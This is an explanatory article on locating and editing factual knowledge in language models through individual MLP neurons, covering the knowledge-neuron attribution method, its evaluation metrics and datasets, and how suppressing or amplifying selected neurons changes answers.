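# Editing and erasing facts in language models by suppressing or amplifying selected neurons

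## What is changed when a fact is edited through neurons, and how is the result judged?

Knowledge editing changes a language model's answers about particular facts without retraining it. A developer may want to correct an error, update an outdated answer, or stop a model from revealing someone's place of birth. Some methods do this by changing individual neurons, the small computing units inside the model. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, using BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. They reported that a few neurons strongly influence the probability BERT assigns to the correct answer to a factual question, and that rewriting those neurons' weights can change the answer.

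### The MLP layer as a memory

BERT and the GPT models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running state for each one as a vector (a list of numbers). The model's blocks, stacked in sequence, each add to this vector. Each block contains an attention module, which carries information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which processes each position separately. At the end, the model compares the running state with a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities.

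An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix has one row per neuron. Multiplying the running state x by row kᵢ gives a single number, and the nonlinear function f turns that number into the neuron's activation, aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ). In the simplest case f replaces negative numbers with zero. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, that lets small negative values through. The second matrix also has one row per neuron, the output vector vᵢ. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results (constant bias terms left out):

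MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, or 36,864 neurons in all. Its running state has 768 numbers.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this sum as a memory lookup, in which each row kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value that the layer returns in proportion to the match. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly sampled neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television programmes. In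 the upper layers, the token that the output vector favoured matched the token that came next in such passages for up to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

The same experiments are a reason for caution about editing only a few neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron in it. An editor who changes a few output vectors is therefore trying to change the result of a sum with hundreds of terms. The key-value reading is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same weighted sum, but the equation does not require a fact to be stored in one neuron or in four. *Locating and Editing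 Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole second matrix as the memory. Its method, rank-one editing (ROME), inserts a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one middle layer.

### From a fact to a prompt

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether a model has the fact, they turn the triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". If the model fills the blank with "Dublin", they count it as knowing the fact.

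BERT and GPT-style models fill the blank in different ways. BERT is a masked model, trained to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, so the blank can stand anywhere in the sentence, as in "___ is the capital of Ireland". A GPT-style model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, so the prompt has to stop where the answer begins. Dai and colleagues studied only neurons at the position of the blank and only one-word answers. A GPT-style model can give an answer of any length, but it builds the answer token by token, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

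### Four operations on a neuron

An attribution score estimates how much each neuron's activation contributes to the probability of the correct answer for a given fact. The fact's knowledge neurons are those that score high across several wordings of the prompt. Dai and colleagues used these neurons in four ways.

| Operation | What changes | New value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | activation aᵢ | 0 | one run |
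| Amplification | activation aᵢ | 2aᵢ | one run |
| Replacing a fact | output vector vᵢ | vᵢ − λ₁t + λ₂t′ | permanent |
| Erasing | output vector vᵢ | zero vector | permanent |

To suppress or amplify neurons, the experimenter overrides their activations while the model computes an answer. The model's weights don't change, so it behaves as before on the next run. Experimenters use these interventions to test whether the neurons matter for the fact.

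Replacing a fact changes the weights. In the formula, t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ is the embedding of the new one. Dai and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 8. The model ranks tokens by comparing its final running state with their embeddings, so adding a large multiple of t′ to a neuron's output vector pushes the prediction towards the new answer when the neuron's activation is positive. This effect is indirect because later blocks still transform the running state. Erasing sets the output vectors to zero, and Dai and colleagues applied it to whole relations, such as place of birth, rather than single facts.

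Within one run, permanently changing a neuron's output vector vᵢ can have the same effect as temporarily changing its activation aᵢ. The neuron adds aᵢvᵢ to the sum, so setting either factor to zero removes its contribution and doubling either one doubles it. However, a new output vector applies at every position of every text the model processes from then on, including texts that have nothing to do with Ireland but happen to activate the neuron. This is the main way a neuron edit can do damage elsewhere.

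Benchmark tables list neuron editing as KN, which does not always make clear which operation the testers used. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used comparison of methods, describes its KN runs in one paragraph both as adding scaled embeddings to the output weights and as doubling the activations. These are different interventions, and doubling the activations adds no information about the new answer.

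### What a good edit should do

Suppose someone edits a model so that it gives Cork as the capital of Ireland. Researchers often edit in falsehoods like this one because the model cannot already have learned them in training. Yao and colleagues judge such an edit by four measures.

Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, such as "Cork" for "The capital of Ireland is ___". Generalization is the share of reworded prompts, such as "Ireland has as its capital the city of ___", for which the model also gives the new answer. Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts for which the answer stays the same, so "The capital of France is ___" should still yield "Paris". Portability concerns questions whose answers depend on the edited fact. The model should answer "Cork" when the prompt says "Éire" instead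 of "Ireland", and "Ireland" when asked which country has Cork as its capital. When asked which river flows through the capital of Ireland, it should now answer the Lee instead of the Liffey. For this last type, called one-step reasoning, Yao and colleagues kept only questions for which the unedited model already seemed to have the linking fact, here that the Lee flows through Cork. A wrong answer is then less likely to mean that the model lacked that fact.

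Locality needs the most care because papers compute it differently. Yao and colleagues compare the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, so an answer that was wrong before and is still wrong counts as preserved. In one of their two tests, Meng and colleagues instead report specificity as plain accuracy on an unrelated fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL scores 24.2% there, so a specificity of 24% after an edit means the test has detected no harm. Yao and colleagues also add harder checks. They ask about other attributes of the edited subject (Ireland's continent, say), put the edited statement in front of an unrelated question to see whether it distracts the model, and run the edited model on other tasks.

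Dai and colleagues worked before these conventions had settled and used their own measures. Their change rate is the share of edits after which the model no longer gives its original answer, and their success rate is the share after which the new answer becomes the top prediction. To measure side effects, they reported how much perplexity rose on other facts with the same relation and on facts with different relations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text or an answer; a model that gives every correct answer a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. It can reveal a loss of confidence that locality would miss because the top answer stays the same. For longer text, Meng and colleagues added fluency, which drops when the model starts repeating itself, and consistency, which is the similarity between the model's text about the subject and reference texts about things that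 really have the new property.

### Three datasets

ParaRel, introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), contains 328 hand-checked sentence patterns for 38 relations, with several wordings for each relation. Dai and colleagues used 34 of the relations, for a total of 27,738 facts. Elazar and colleagues built the set to test unedited models, and found that BERT-base gave the same answer to both prompts in only 58.5% of equivalent pairs, even when choosing from a restricted list of answers. When an edit fails on a reworded prompt, the cause may therefore be an inconsistency that BERT already had.

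The question set known as zsRE comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017). To train systems that extract facts from text, the researchers had crowd workers turn relations into ordinary questions. Editing researchers pair each question with a machine-generated rewording and an unrelated question.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, with 21,919 records, because models often gave high probability to the zsRE answers before any edit. Each record replaces a true object with a false one. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reproduces an example in which the edit changes the composer Leonardo Balada's place of employment from Pittsburgh to Paris. The reworded prompt puts an irrelevant sentence about an army camp before "Leonardo Balada worked in". A locality prompt tests whether the model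 still gives Pittsburgh as Carlo Rovelli's place of employment. Such neighbouring subjects make a stricter test than random questions because a clumsy edit is most likely to affect similar cases.

### Ranking first, or only ahead of the old answer

Editing papers use two criteria to calculate success rates. The top-answer test requires the new answer to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, while the pairwise test only requires it to be more probable than the old answer. The following invented probabilities for "The capital of Ireland is ___" show how much the two tests can differ.

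| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin (old) | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Cork (new) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Belfast | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Galway | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| all other tokens together | 0.20 | 0.40 |

After the edit, Cork has a probability of 0.12 and Dublin 0.08, so the edit passes the pairwise test. But the model would answer "Belfast", so the edit fails the top-answer test. In Dai and colleagues' terms, it counts toward the change rate but not the success rate. When answers are one token long, any edit that passes the top-answer test also passes the pairwise test, because the most probable token in the vocabulary is more probable than the old answer.

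Researchers call both criteria "efficacy". Meng and colleagues use the top-answer test on zsRE and the pairwise test on CounterFact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out that datasets like zsRE do not supply an old answer to compare with. On CounterFact, the unedited GPT-2 XL already gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases, so a method's pairwise score has to be compared with that baseline.

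Pohl and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring method matters by scoring the same edits in several ways. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted 16 facts at a time with MEMIT, a successor of rank-one editing that spreads its changes over several layers. On CounterFact's test prompts, MEMIT scored 0.866 by the pairwise test and 0.312 by the top-answer test. Among the four methods they compared, it ranked first on the pairwise test and last on the top-answer test. The unedited model scored 0.614 and 0.095 on the two tests, probably in part because the neighbour prompts call for no change.

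Edits are also harder to judge when the answer is longer than one token. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which appends the correct answer to the question and collects the model's prediction for each answer token in a single pass (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola". Many tests also ignore anything the model would have written beyond the length of the correct answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed these aids, let the edited models answer freely and had another language model grade the answers. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong before editing, six methods averaged 38.5%, whereas conventional scoring had typically given about 96%. The score for rank-one editing fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

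None of the six was a neuron edit. The BERT experiments used one-word blanks, which rule out this kind of inflation, so the success rate that Dai and colleagues reported is stricter than many later ones. KN scores on GPT-style models can be inflated this way when the answers run to several tokens.

Judging an edit by freely generated text can also produce errors. Pohl and colleagues found that a simple search for the target word marked "Rome" as a correct completion of "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" because the model went on to say, rightly or wrongly, that he was born there. Evaluation has nonetheless moved toward free generation, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core measure. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that a test of the output text cannot establish whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the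 model, an objection that applies to every score described here.

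## How does attribution choose the neurons?

Dai and colleagues narrow BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons to about four per fact. They score every neuron on several prompts that word the fact differently, and drop the low scorers for each prompt. They then keep the neurons that remain for most of the prompts.

### Scoring a neuron on one prompt

When BERT runs normally on the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", a given neuron has some activation ā at the blank. If an experimenter replaces ā with another number a, BERT's probability for "Dublin" becomes a function of a, written P(a). P(ā) is the ordinary probability of the correct answer, and P(0) is the probability with the neuron suppressed.

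The slope of P at ā would be a quick measure of the neuron's influence, but it can mislead. If the curve has already levelled off at ā, the slope there is close to zero even though the neuron did much to raise the probability. Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, avoids this by collecting slopes along the whole way from zero to ā. Dai and colleagues define the attribution score as

Attr = ā · ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

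where P′ is the slope of P, and α runs from 0 to 1 so that αā runs from zero to the original activation. They approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced points:

Attr ≈ (ā/20) · [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

In an invented example, ā is 2 and P(a) = 0.48 + 0.06a + 0.005a², so "Dublin" has a probability of 0.62 at the original activation. The slope is 0.06 + 0.01a. Its values at the 20 points add up to 1.41, and multiplying by 2/20 gives a score of 0.141, close to the exact integral of 0.14.

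### From scores to a handful of neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. If the highest score is 0.141, the threshold is about 0.028. Because the threshold is relative, they keep some neurons even for a prompt on which no neuron matters much.

Some neurons that pass the threshold may contribute through grammar or word choice and have little to do with the fact. Dai and colleagues assumed that differently worded prompts for one fact share the neurons that express it, and that sufficiently varied prompts do not share the other neurons. They therefore keep a neuron only if it passes the threshold on more than p% of the fact's prompts, with p starting at 70. For a fact with nine prompts, 70% is 6.3, so a neuron must pass on at least seven. The table continues the invented example.

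| Neuron | Score on "The capital of Ireland is ___" | Above 0.028? | Prompts passed, of nine | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.141 | yes | 9 | yes |
| B | 0.050 | yes | 7 | yes |
| C | 0.090 | yes | 4 | no |
| D | 0.020 | no | 7 | yes |
| E | −0.060 | no | 0 | no |

Neuron C has the second-highest score on this prompt but matters for only four wordings, so the filter removes it. Neuron D falls below the threshold on this prompt but stays because it passes on seven others. Neuron E has a negative score, meaning it works against "Dublin", and the procedure never selects such neurons. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the same integral to measure both positive and negative contributions.

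In the last step, Dai and colleagues adjust p for each relation, raising or lowering it by five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact lies between two and five. Some adjustments don't change how many prompts are required. With nine prompts, the requirement is seven at both 70% and 75%, eight at 80%, and six at 65%. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the rule as "at least" 70% instead of "more than" 70%. This makes no difference for nine prompts, but with ten the requirement would be seven under their version and eight under the original.

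The procedure therefore sets the small number of neurons per fact, so that number isn't evidence that BERT keeps a fact in so few places. Niu and colleagues also object that the count depends on the two thresholds. They propose comparing the full pattern of scores across prompts instead, which requires neither threshold. The result is 1 if all the patterns are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

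The filter will also pass a neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" in almost any sentence about Ireland, because all nine prompts have the same answer. In an independent open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, the example prompts for the capital of France include "The eiffel tower is situated in [MASK]" and one about the country's most populous city. The answer to both is Paris, but neither states that Paris is the capital. The replication's list of future work includes adding negative examples, which are prompts that express a different fact in the same way.

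Niu and colleagues also ran the procedure on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. In BERT, "this" and "that" shared one high-scoring neuron in layer 10, and "these" and "those" shared another in layer 9. A neuron that passes the filter has helped produce the same answer in several sentences, but it may carry a fact, a word association or a grammatical feature.

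### What the score equals

The formula simplifies when only one neuron changes. Substituting u = αā, so that du = ā dα, gives

ā · ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα = ∫₀^ā P′(u) du = P(ā) − P(0)

The last step follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for negative activations too. In the invented example, P(ā) − P(0) = 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14, the exact value found above. The shape of the curve between the two endpoints does not matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the general result that the total of such an integral depends only on its endpoints.

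As written, the attribution score is the amount by which the correct answer's probability falls when that one neuron is suppressed. The highest-scoring neurons are therefore those whose individual suppression lowers the probability most. When Dai and colleagues later suppress the chosen neurons and the probability drops, the experiment largely repeats the measurement used to choose them.

The suppression experiment doesn't exactly repeat the attribution measurement, because it suppresses all of a fact's knowledge neurons together, and their individual effects need not add up. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to raise BERT's probability for "Dublin" from 0.10 to 0.50. Suppressing one changes nothing, so both score zero and the procedure misses them, although suppressing the pair would lower the probability by 0.40. If both neurons are instead required to reach 0.50, each scores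 0.40, but suppressing the pair still lowers the probability by only 0.40, half the sum of their scores.

The attribution score doesn't measure the effect of amplification, because the integral stops at ā and doubling the activation changes the probability by P(2ā) − P(ā). In the invented example, doubling would raise the probability from 0.62 to 0.80, a larger change than the loss from suppression. If the curve levelled off at ā, doubling would have no effect. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga report in *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* that output probabilities respond linearly to a neuron's activation. If the response stays linear up to 2ā, doubling a neuron's activation should raise the probability by about as much as setting it to zero lowers it.

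A high score also does not guarantee that a neuron will have an effect on new prompts. The filter reduces this risk somewhat by keeping only neurons that matter for most of the wordings tried, but Dai and colleagues mention no separate set of prompts for their suppression test. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selects neurons on a training set and suppresses them on separate test questions, so a drop in performance cannot come merely from selecting and testing on the same examples.

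### One neuron at a time or a whole layer?

The equality with single-neuron suppression holds only if the program scales one neuron while the others in its layer keep their normal activations. The reported running time makes that unlikely. Dai and colleagues needed an average of 13.3 seconds on Nvidia V100 graphics processors to find the neurons for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each neuron separately would take 9 prompts × 20 steps × 36,864 neurons, or about 6.6 million runs of the model, each with a slope calculation. That is about half a million runs per second, far too many for a V100. If the program scales all 3,072 activations in a layer together, one calculation gives all their slopes. Nine prompts, 20 steps and 12 layers then require 2,160 runs, or about 160 per second, which is plausible.

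When all the activations in a layer change together, the individual scores have a different meaning. They still add up to the answer's normal probability minus its probability with the entire layer at zero, but each neuron's share of that total depends on the path the activations take. The two-neuron cases above show the difference, with both activations set to 1 and the probability given by the formula in the first column.

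| P(a, b) | Loss from suppressing one neuron | Loss from suppressing both | Score of each neuron when both scale together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.4(a + b − ab), either is enough | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 + 0.4ab, both are needed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Scaling all the neurons in the layer together helps in the first case because it finds two neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other. But the score of 0.20 no longer predicts the effect of suppressing a single neuron. If Dai and colleagues' program works this way, their suppression experiment is a more independent test than the written formula implies.

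*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes another path. This method gradually changes the model's input from a neutral baseline to the real one and follows the layer's activations as they change. These activations need not grow in proportion to one another, so it can rank the same neurons differently.

### The neurons selected in BERT

Across the 27,738 ParaRel facts, the procedure selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in BERT's top layers. It chose two neurons for the fact linking Ireland and Dublin, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. It chose four for the fact that Kuwait is in Asia, one of them as low as layer 6.

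Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The low overlap between relations is good evidence that the procedure does not simply select the same highly active neurons every time. The overlap within a relation is a concern for editing single facts, because about 30% of the neurons selected for one capital are also selected for another. Some of these shared neurons may help BERT produce capitals, or city names in general, so editing them to change the answer for Ireland risks changing the answer for France.

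### Activation alone as a score

Dai and colleagues compared their method with a simpler baseline that uses the activation ā itself as the score. They applied the same kind of cut and filter, again aiming for two to five neurons per fact, and the baseline selected an average of 3.96.

| | Attribution score | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
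| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Almost half of the neurons that the baseline picks for one fact are also picked for a fact of an entirely different kind. These neurons appear to be highly active on most text. Suppressing them barely affected the correct answer.

A test on web text gave similar results. For each fact, Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect up to ten texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and up to ten that had to mention only the subject. They masked the answer in the first group and random words in the second, and added a third group of randomly sampled prompts. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in the first group, 0.019 in the second and −0.018 in the third. The baseline's neurons averaged 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244, so they were strongly active whether or not the text related to the fact. Because these texts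 were not used to choose the neurons, this test is a better check on the selection than suppression on the original prompts.

The activation baseline is weak, though, because it ignores the answer. Activation measures how strongly a neuron writes to the running state, but the neuron may be raising the probability of a competing word. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in GPT-style models. When they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the largest activations, the average probability of the correct answer rose slightly, from 7.1% to 8.6% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 22.9% in Llama-7B. Beating this baseline shows that the score has to take the answer into account, but not that integrated gradients is the best way to do so.

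### Moving the procedure to GPT-style models

The replication *knowledge neurons* extended the method to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. For these models, it scores the neurons at the last position of the prompt. For an answer of several tokens, it calculates the gradients once per token and averages them. Its example uses thresholds of 0.3 times the highest score and half of the prompts, compared with 0.2 times and 70% in the original.

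To handle longer answers, *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons* replaces the probability of one word under the integral with the sum of the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens. By the same derivation, a neuron's score becomes log P(ā) − log P(0), where P is the probability of the whole answer. A neuron that raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore scores as high as one that raises it from 0.1 to 1.

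Other variants change the starting point or the filter. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline vector that need not be zero. When it isn't zero, the score no longer corresponds to suppression, even for a single neuron. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) looks for neurons that are used for the same fact in several languages. It estimates how uncertain a neuron's score is across rewordings and translations, and sets the threshold adaptively.

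All the gradient methods need much more computation as models grow. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or about 352,000 in total. That is nearly ten times as many as BERT-base, and each run of the model also takes far more computation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* identifies the repeated forward and backward passes as an obstacle to scoring every neuron in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters.

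### Scoring without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou avoid the repeated passes. They run the model once and record the running state x just before an MLP layer adds its output. A neuron with activation a and output vector v contributes av to that state, and its score is

log p(x + av) − log p(x)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer when x, or x + av, skips all the later blocks and goes to the final comparison with the vocabulary. The score therefore measures the neuron's direct effect on the answer's probability, whereas integrated gradients also includes its effect through later blocks.

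To test the score, they used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, keeping only those for which the model already ranked the correct answer among its top ten predictions. This gave 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question they zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. None of the seven other scores they tried produced a larger drop, although the next-best score for each model came close, lowering the probability to 3.6% and 10.0% respectively. They did not include integrated gradients in the comparison, so the experiment shows that a score that needs much less compute can find neurons that matter, but not that it finds better neurons than Dai and colleagues' procedure.

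The choice between probability and log probability also affects where the neurons seem to be. In Llama-7B, which has layers 0 to 31, the increase in log probability selected neurons from layer 17 upwards. The increase in plain probability selected only neurons from layer 23 upwards, because the answer's probability rises mostly in the later layers. Dai and colleagues also used plain probability, which may partly explain why they found neurons concentrated in BERT's top layers, although their score and model differ from Yu and Ananiadou's.

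A neuron in a lower layer may contribute little to the answer directly but still matter because it activates a neuron in a higher layer. Yu and Ananiadou call these "query neurons" and the ones that write the answer "value neurons". To find query neurons, they multiply each neuron's output vector by the key of a value neuron. A large result means the first neuron helps activate the second. They applied this mainly to MLP neurons that feed the attention modules. Zeroing the top 1,000 for each question cut the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models. A filter that keeps only four or five neurons near the output is likely to miss these query neurons.

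A short list of top-scoring neurons also leaves out many smaller contributions. For questions about languages, the scores of Llama-7B's top 100 MLP neurons added up to 6.4, while all the positive scores added up to 77.4. The total over all the neurons was only 2.5, because tens of thousands of small contributions for and against the answer nearly cancelled.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) applies the same score to whole layers instead of single neurons, in GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B before and after an edit. In successful edits, attention modules in the middle and later layers promoted the new answer most, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. Dai and colleagues' procedure uses attribution only on the unedited model, so it identifies what supports the old answer. The components that support the new answer after an edit may be elsewhere.

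### Scoring answers that are sentences

*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) keeps integrated gradients but changes most of the rest of the procedure. Its method, QRNCA, turns each question into a multiple-choice item and has the model reply with only the letter of the correct option, so that a single token can stand for an answer of any length. The method also uses several prompt templates and shuffles the options so that no letter stays tied to the correct answer.

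Llama's MLP layers also require a change to the formula, because a neuron's activation in these layers is the product of two numbers, f and g. Here f is a weighted sum of the running state, and g is another weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function. Chen and colleagues scale f from zero to its normal value and report that this finds better neurons than scaling g. The formula alone doesn't explain the difference, because setting either factor to zero switches the neuron off, so both versions give the same score for one neuron at a time.

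In place of the 70% filter, QRNCA adds up a neuron's scores over all versions of a question and then multiplies the sum by a penalty for turning up everywhere:

log(number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1))

With 552 questions and natural logarithms, the score of a neuron selected for five questions is multiplied by 4.5, and the score of one selected for 500 is multiplied by 0.1. Chen and colleagues then remove the "common neurons" that still recur across many questions. Some of these promote option letters or words like "and" and "the". The original filter compares wordings of one fact and has no such step.

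The tests used Llama-2-7B, with 552 school-exam questions from six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. The method selected about 13 neurons per question in the first set and 15 in the second. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changes the probability of the correct answer. The score is the average change on the question the neurons were selected for, divided by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect their own question no more than unrelated ones.

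| Method | Subjects, suppressed | Subjects, amplified | Languages, suppressed | Languages, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, adapted to multiple choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| QRNCA, common neurons left in | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| QRNCA | 5.6 | 4.4 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

On the exam questions, the adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method did no better than picking the most active neurons. The multiple-choice format probably explains part of this, because every correct answer is one of a few letters, and neurons that promote those letters will score well on many questions. The improvement from removing common neurons fits that explanation. A ratio can be large even when the effect on the question itself is modest, if the change on unrelated questions is very small.

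## How much do zeroing and doubling change the answer?

Dai and colleagues selected knowledge neurons in BERT-base for all 27,738 ParaRel facts, then zeroed or doubled those neurons' activations. Zeroing lowered the correct answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling raised it by 31.17%. As a baseline, they did the same to neurons chosen only for high activation.

| Neurons changed | Suppression | Amplification |
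|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Highly active neurons | −1.47% | −1.27% |

The direction of the change was consistent across the 34 relations for the knowledge neurons, but less so for the baseline's neurons. For example, suppressing the baseline's neurons raised the correct answer's probability for the relation between a product and its developer.

The 31.17% rise from doubling the activations is more informative than the result of setting them to zero, because the attribution score is built on the effect of zeroing them, not doubling them.

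### Averages of relative changes

The percentages are relative to the starting probability. If p is the normal probability of the correct answer and p′ is the probability after the intervention, the change ratio is (p′ − p)/p. A fall from 0.60 to 0.426 and a fall from 0.0060 to 0.00426 therefore both count as 29%. Dai and colleagues plot the average ratio for each relation and give one overall average, but they do not state whether it weights the relations equally or by their number of facts.

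Averaging relative changes gives improbable answers as much influence as probable ones. Suppose suppression lowers the probability of one answer from 0.60 to 0.54 and another from 0.01 to 0.005. The relative changes are −10% and −50%, which average to −30%, but the average probability drops only from 0.305 to 0.2725, or about 11%.

BERT-base gives many correct answers very low probabilities. Before any intervention, its perplexity on place-of-birth facts is 1,450, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.07% for the right city. A 31% rise would bring that to 0.09%, and BERT would almost certainly still name the wrong city.

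A probability can fall by at most 100%, but a small one can rise by several hundred per cent, so a minority of facts could account for much of the average increase under amplification. Dai and colleagues do not report how widely the ratios vary within a relation.

### Compared with what?

The comparison neurons were highly active. Zeroing such a neuron removes a relatively large contribution from the layer's sum, yet doing so barely changed BERT's answers, so the size of a neuron's activation cannot explain the 29% fall. Zeroing four neurons drawn at random from 36,864 would probably have had even less effect, but Dai and colleagues used random neurons only in their later experiment on rewriting output vectors.

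A more serious gap is that they do not report how suppression affected the answers for other facts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which covers 21 language models, reports that zeroing as few as three well-chosen neurons can make a model with billions of parameters collapse. After such zeroing, three 70-billion-parameter models scored zero on seven benchmarks, including one of short factual questions. If the neurons listed for a fact included one of these, suppressing them would lower the probability of every correct answer. This is unlikely as a general explanation, because facts with different relations share almost no knowledge neurons in BERT. However, suppressing the neurons for one capital may still damage the answers for other capitals.

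Chen and colleagues included both missing controls, random neurons and unrelated questions, in their tests on Llama-2-7B. On the factual questions in six languages, random neurons had ratios of 1.0 under suppression and 2.0 under amplification. The adapted method's knowledge neurons had higher ratios on both, so the method beat chance. On the exam questions, random neurons had ratios of 0.55 and 1.0, and under amplification the adapted method only matched them. The random neurons' result on the factual questions also shows that the ratio can reach 2.0 by chance.

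The clearest comparison with random neurons comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which restores neurons' activations instead of zeroing or doubling them. It examines factual prompts with a negation added, which makes the original answer much less likely. Restoring 256 selected neurons, which undoes part of the negation's effect, raised the original answer's log-probability by 4.05 nats, multiplying its probability by about 57. It lowered the alternative answer's log-probability by 2.47 nats. On a normalized measure of the gap between the two answers, the shift was 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The same test on Gemma 3-4B gave 22.0% and −0.3%. The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, although there are 256 of them instead of four.

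### When does the answer itself change?

An answer can lose much of its probability and still be the model's top prediction. If BERT assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.10, a relative fall of 29% leaves the correct answer at 0.43. The lost 0.17 goes to other tokens, and the table shows two ways it could be divided among them.

| Answer | Normal run | Lost probability shared in proportion | All of it goes to the runner-up |
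|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Runner-up | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| All other tokens | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The correct answer stays first in both cases. If the other tokens share the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the runner-up would have to start at about 0.30 to overtake it. For a runner-up at 0.10 to overtake it, suppression would have to remove two thirds of the correct answer's probability. Amplification can also leave the top answer unchanged. If the correct answer has 0.10 and a wrong answer has 0.30, a 31% rise brings the correct answer to 0.13, and the model still gets the question wrong.

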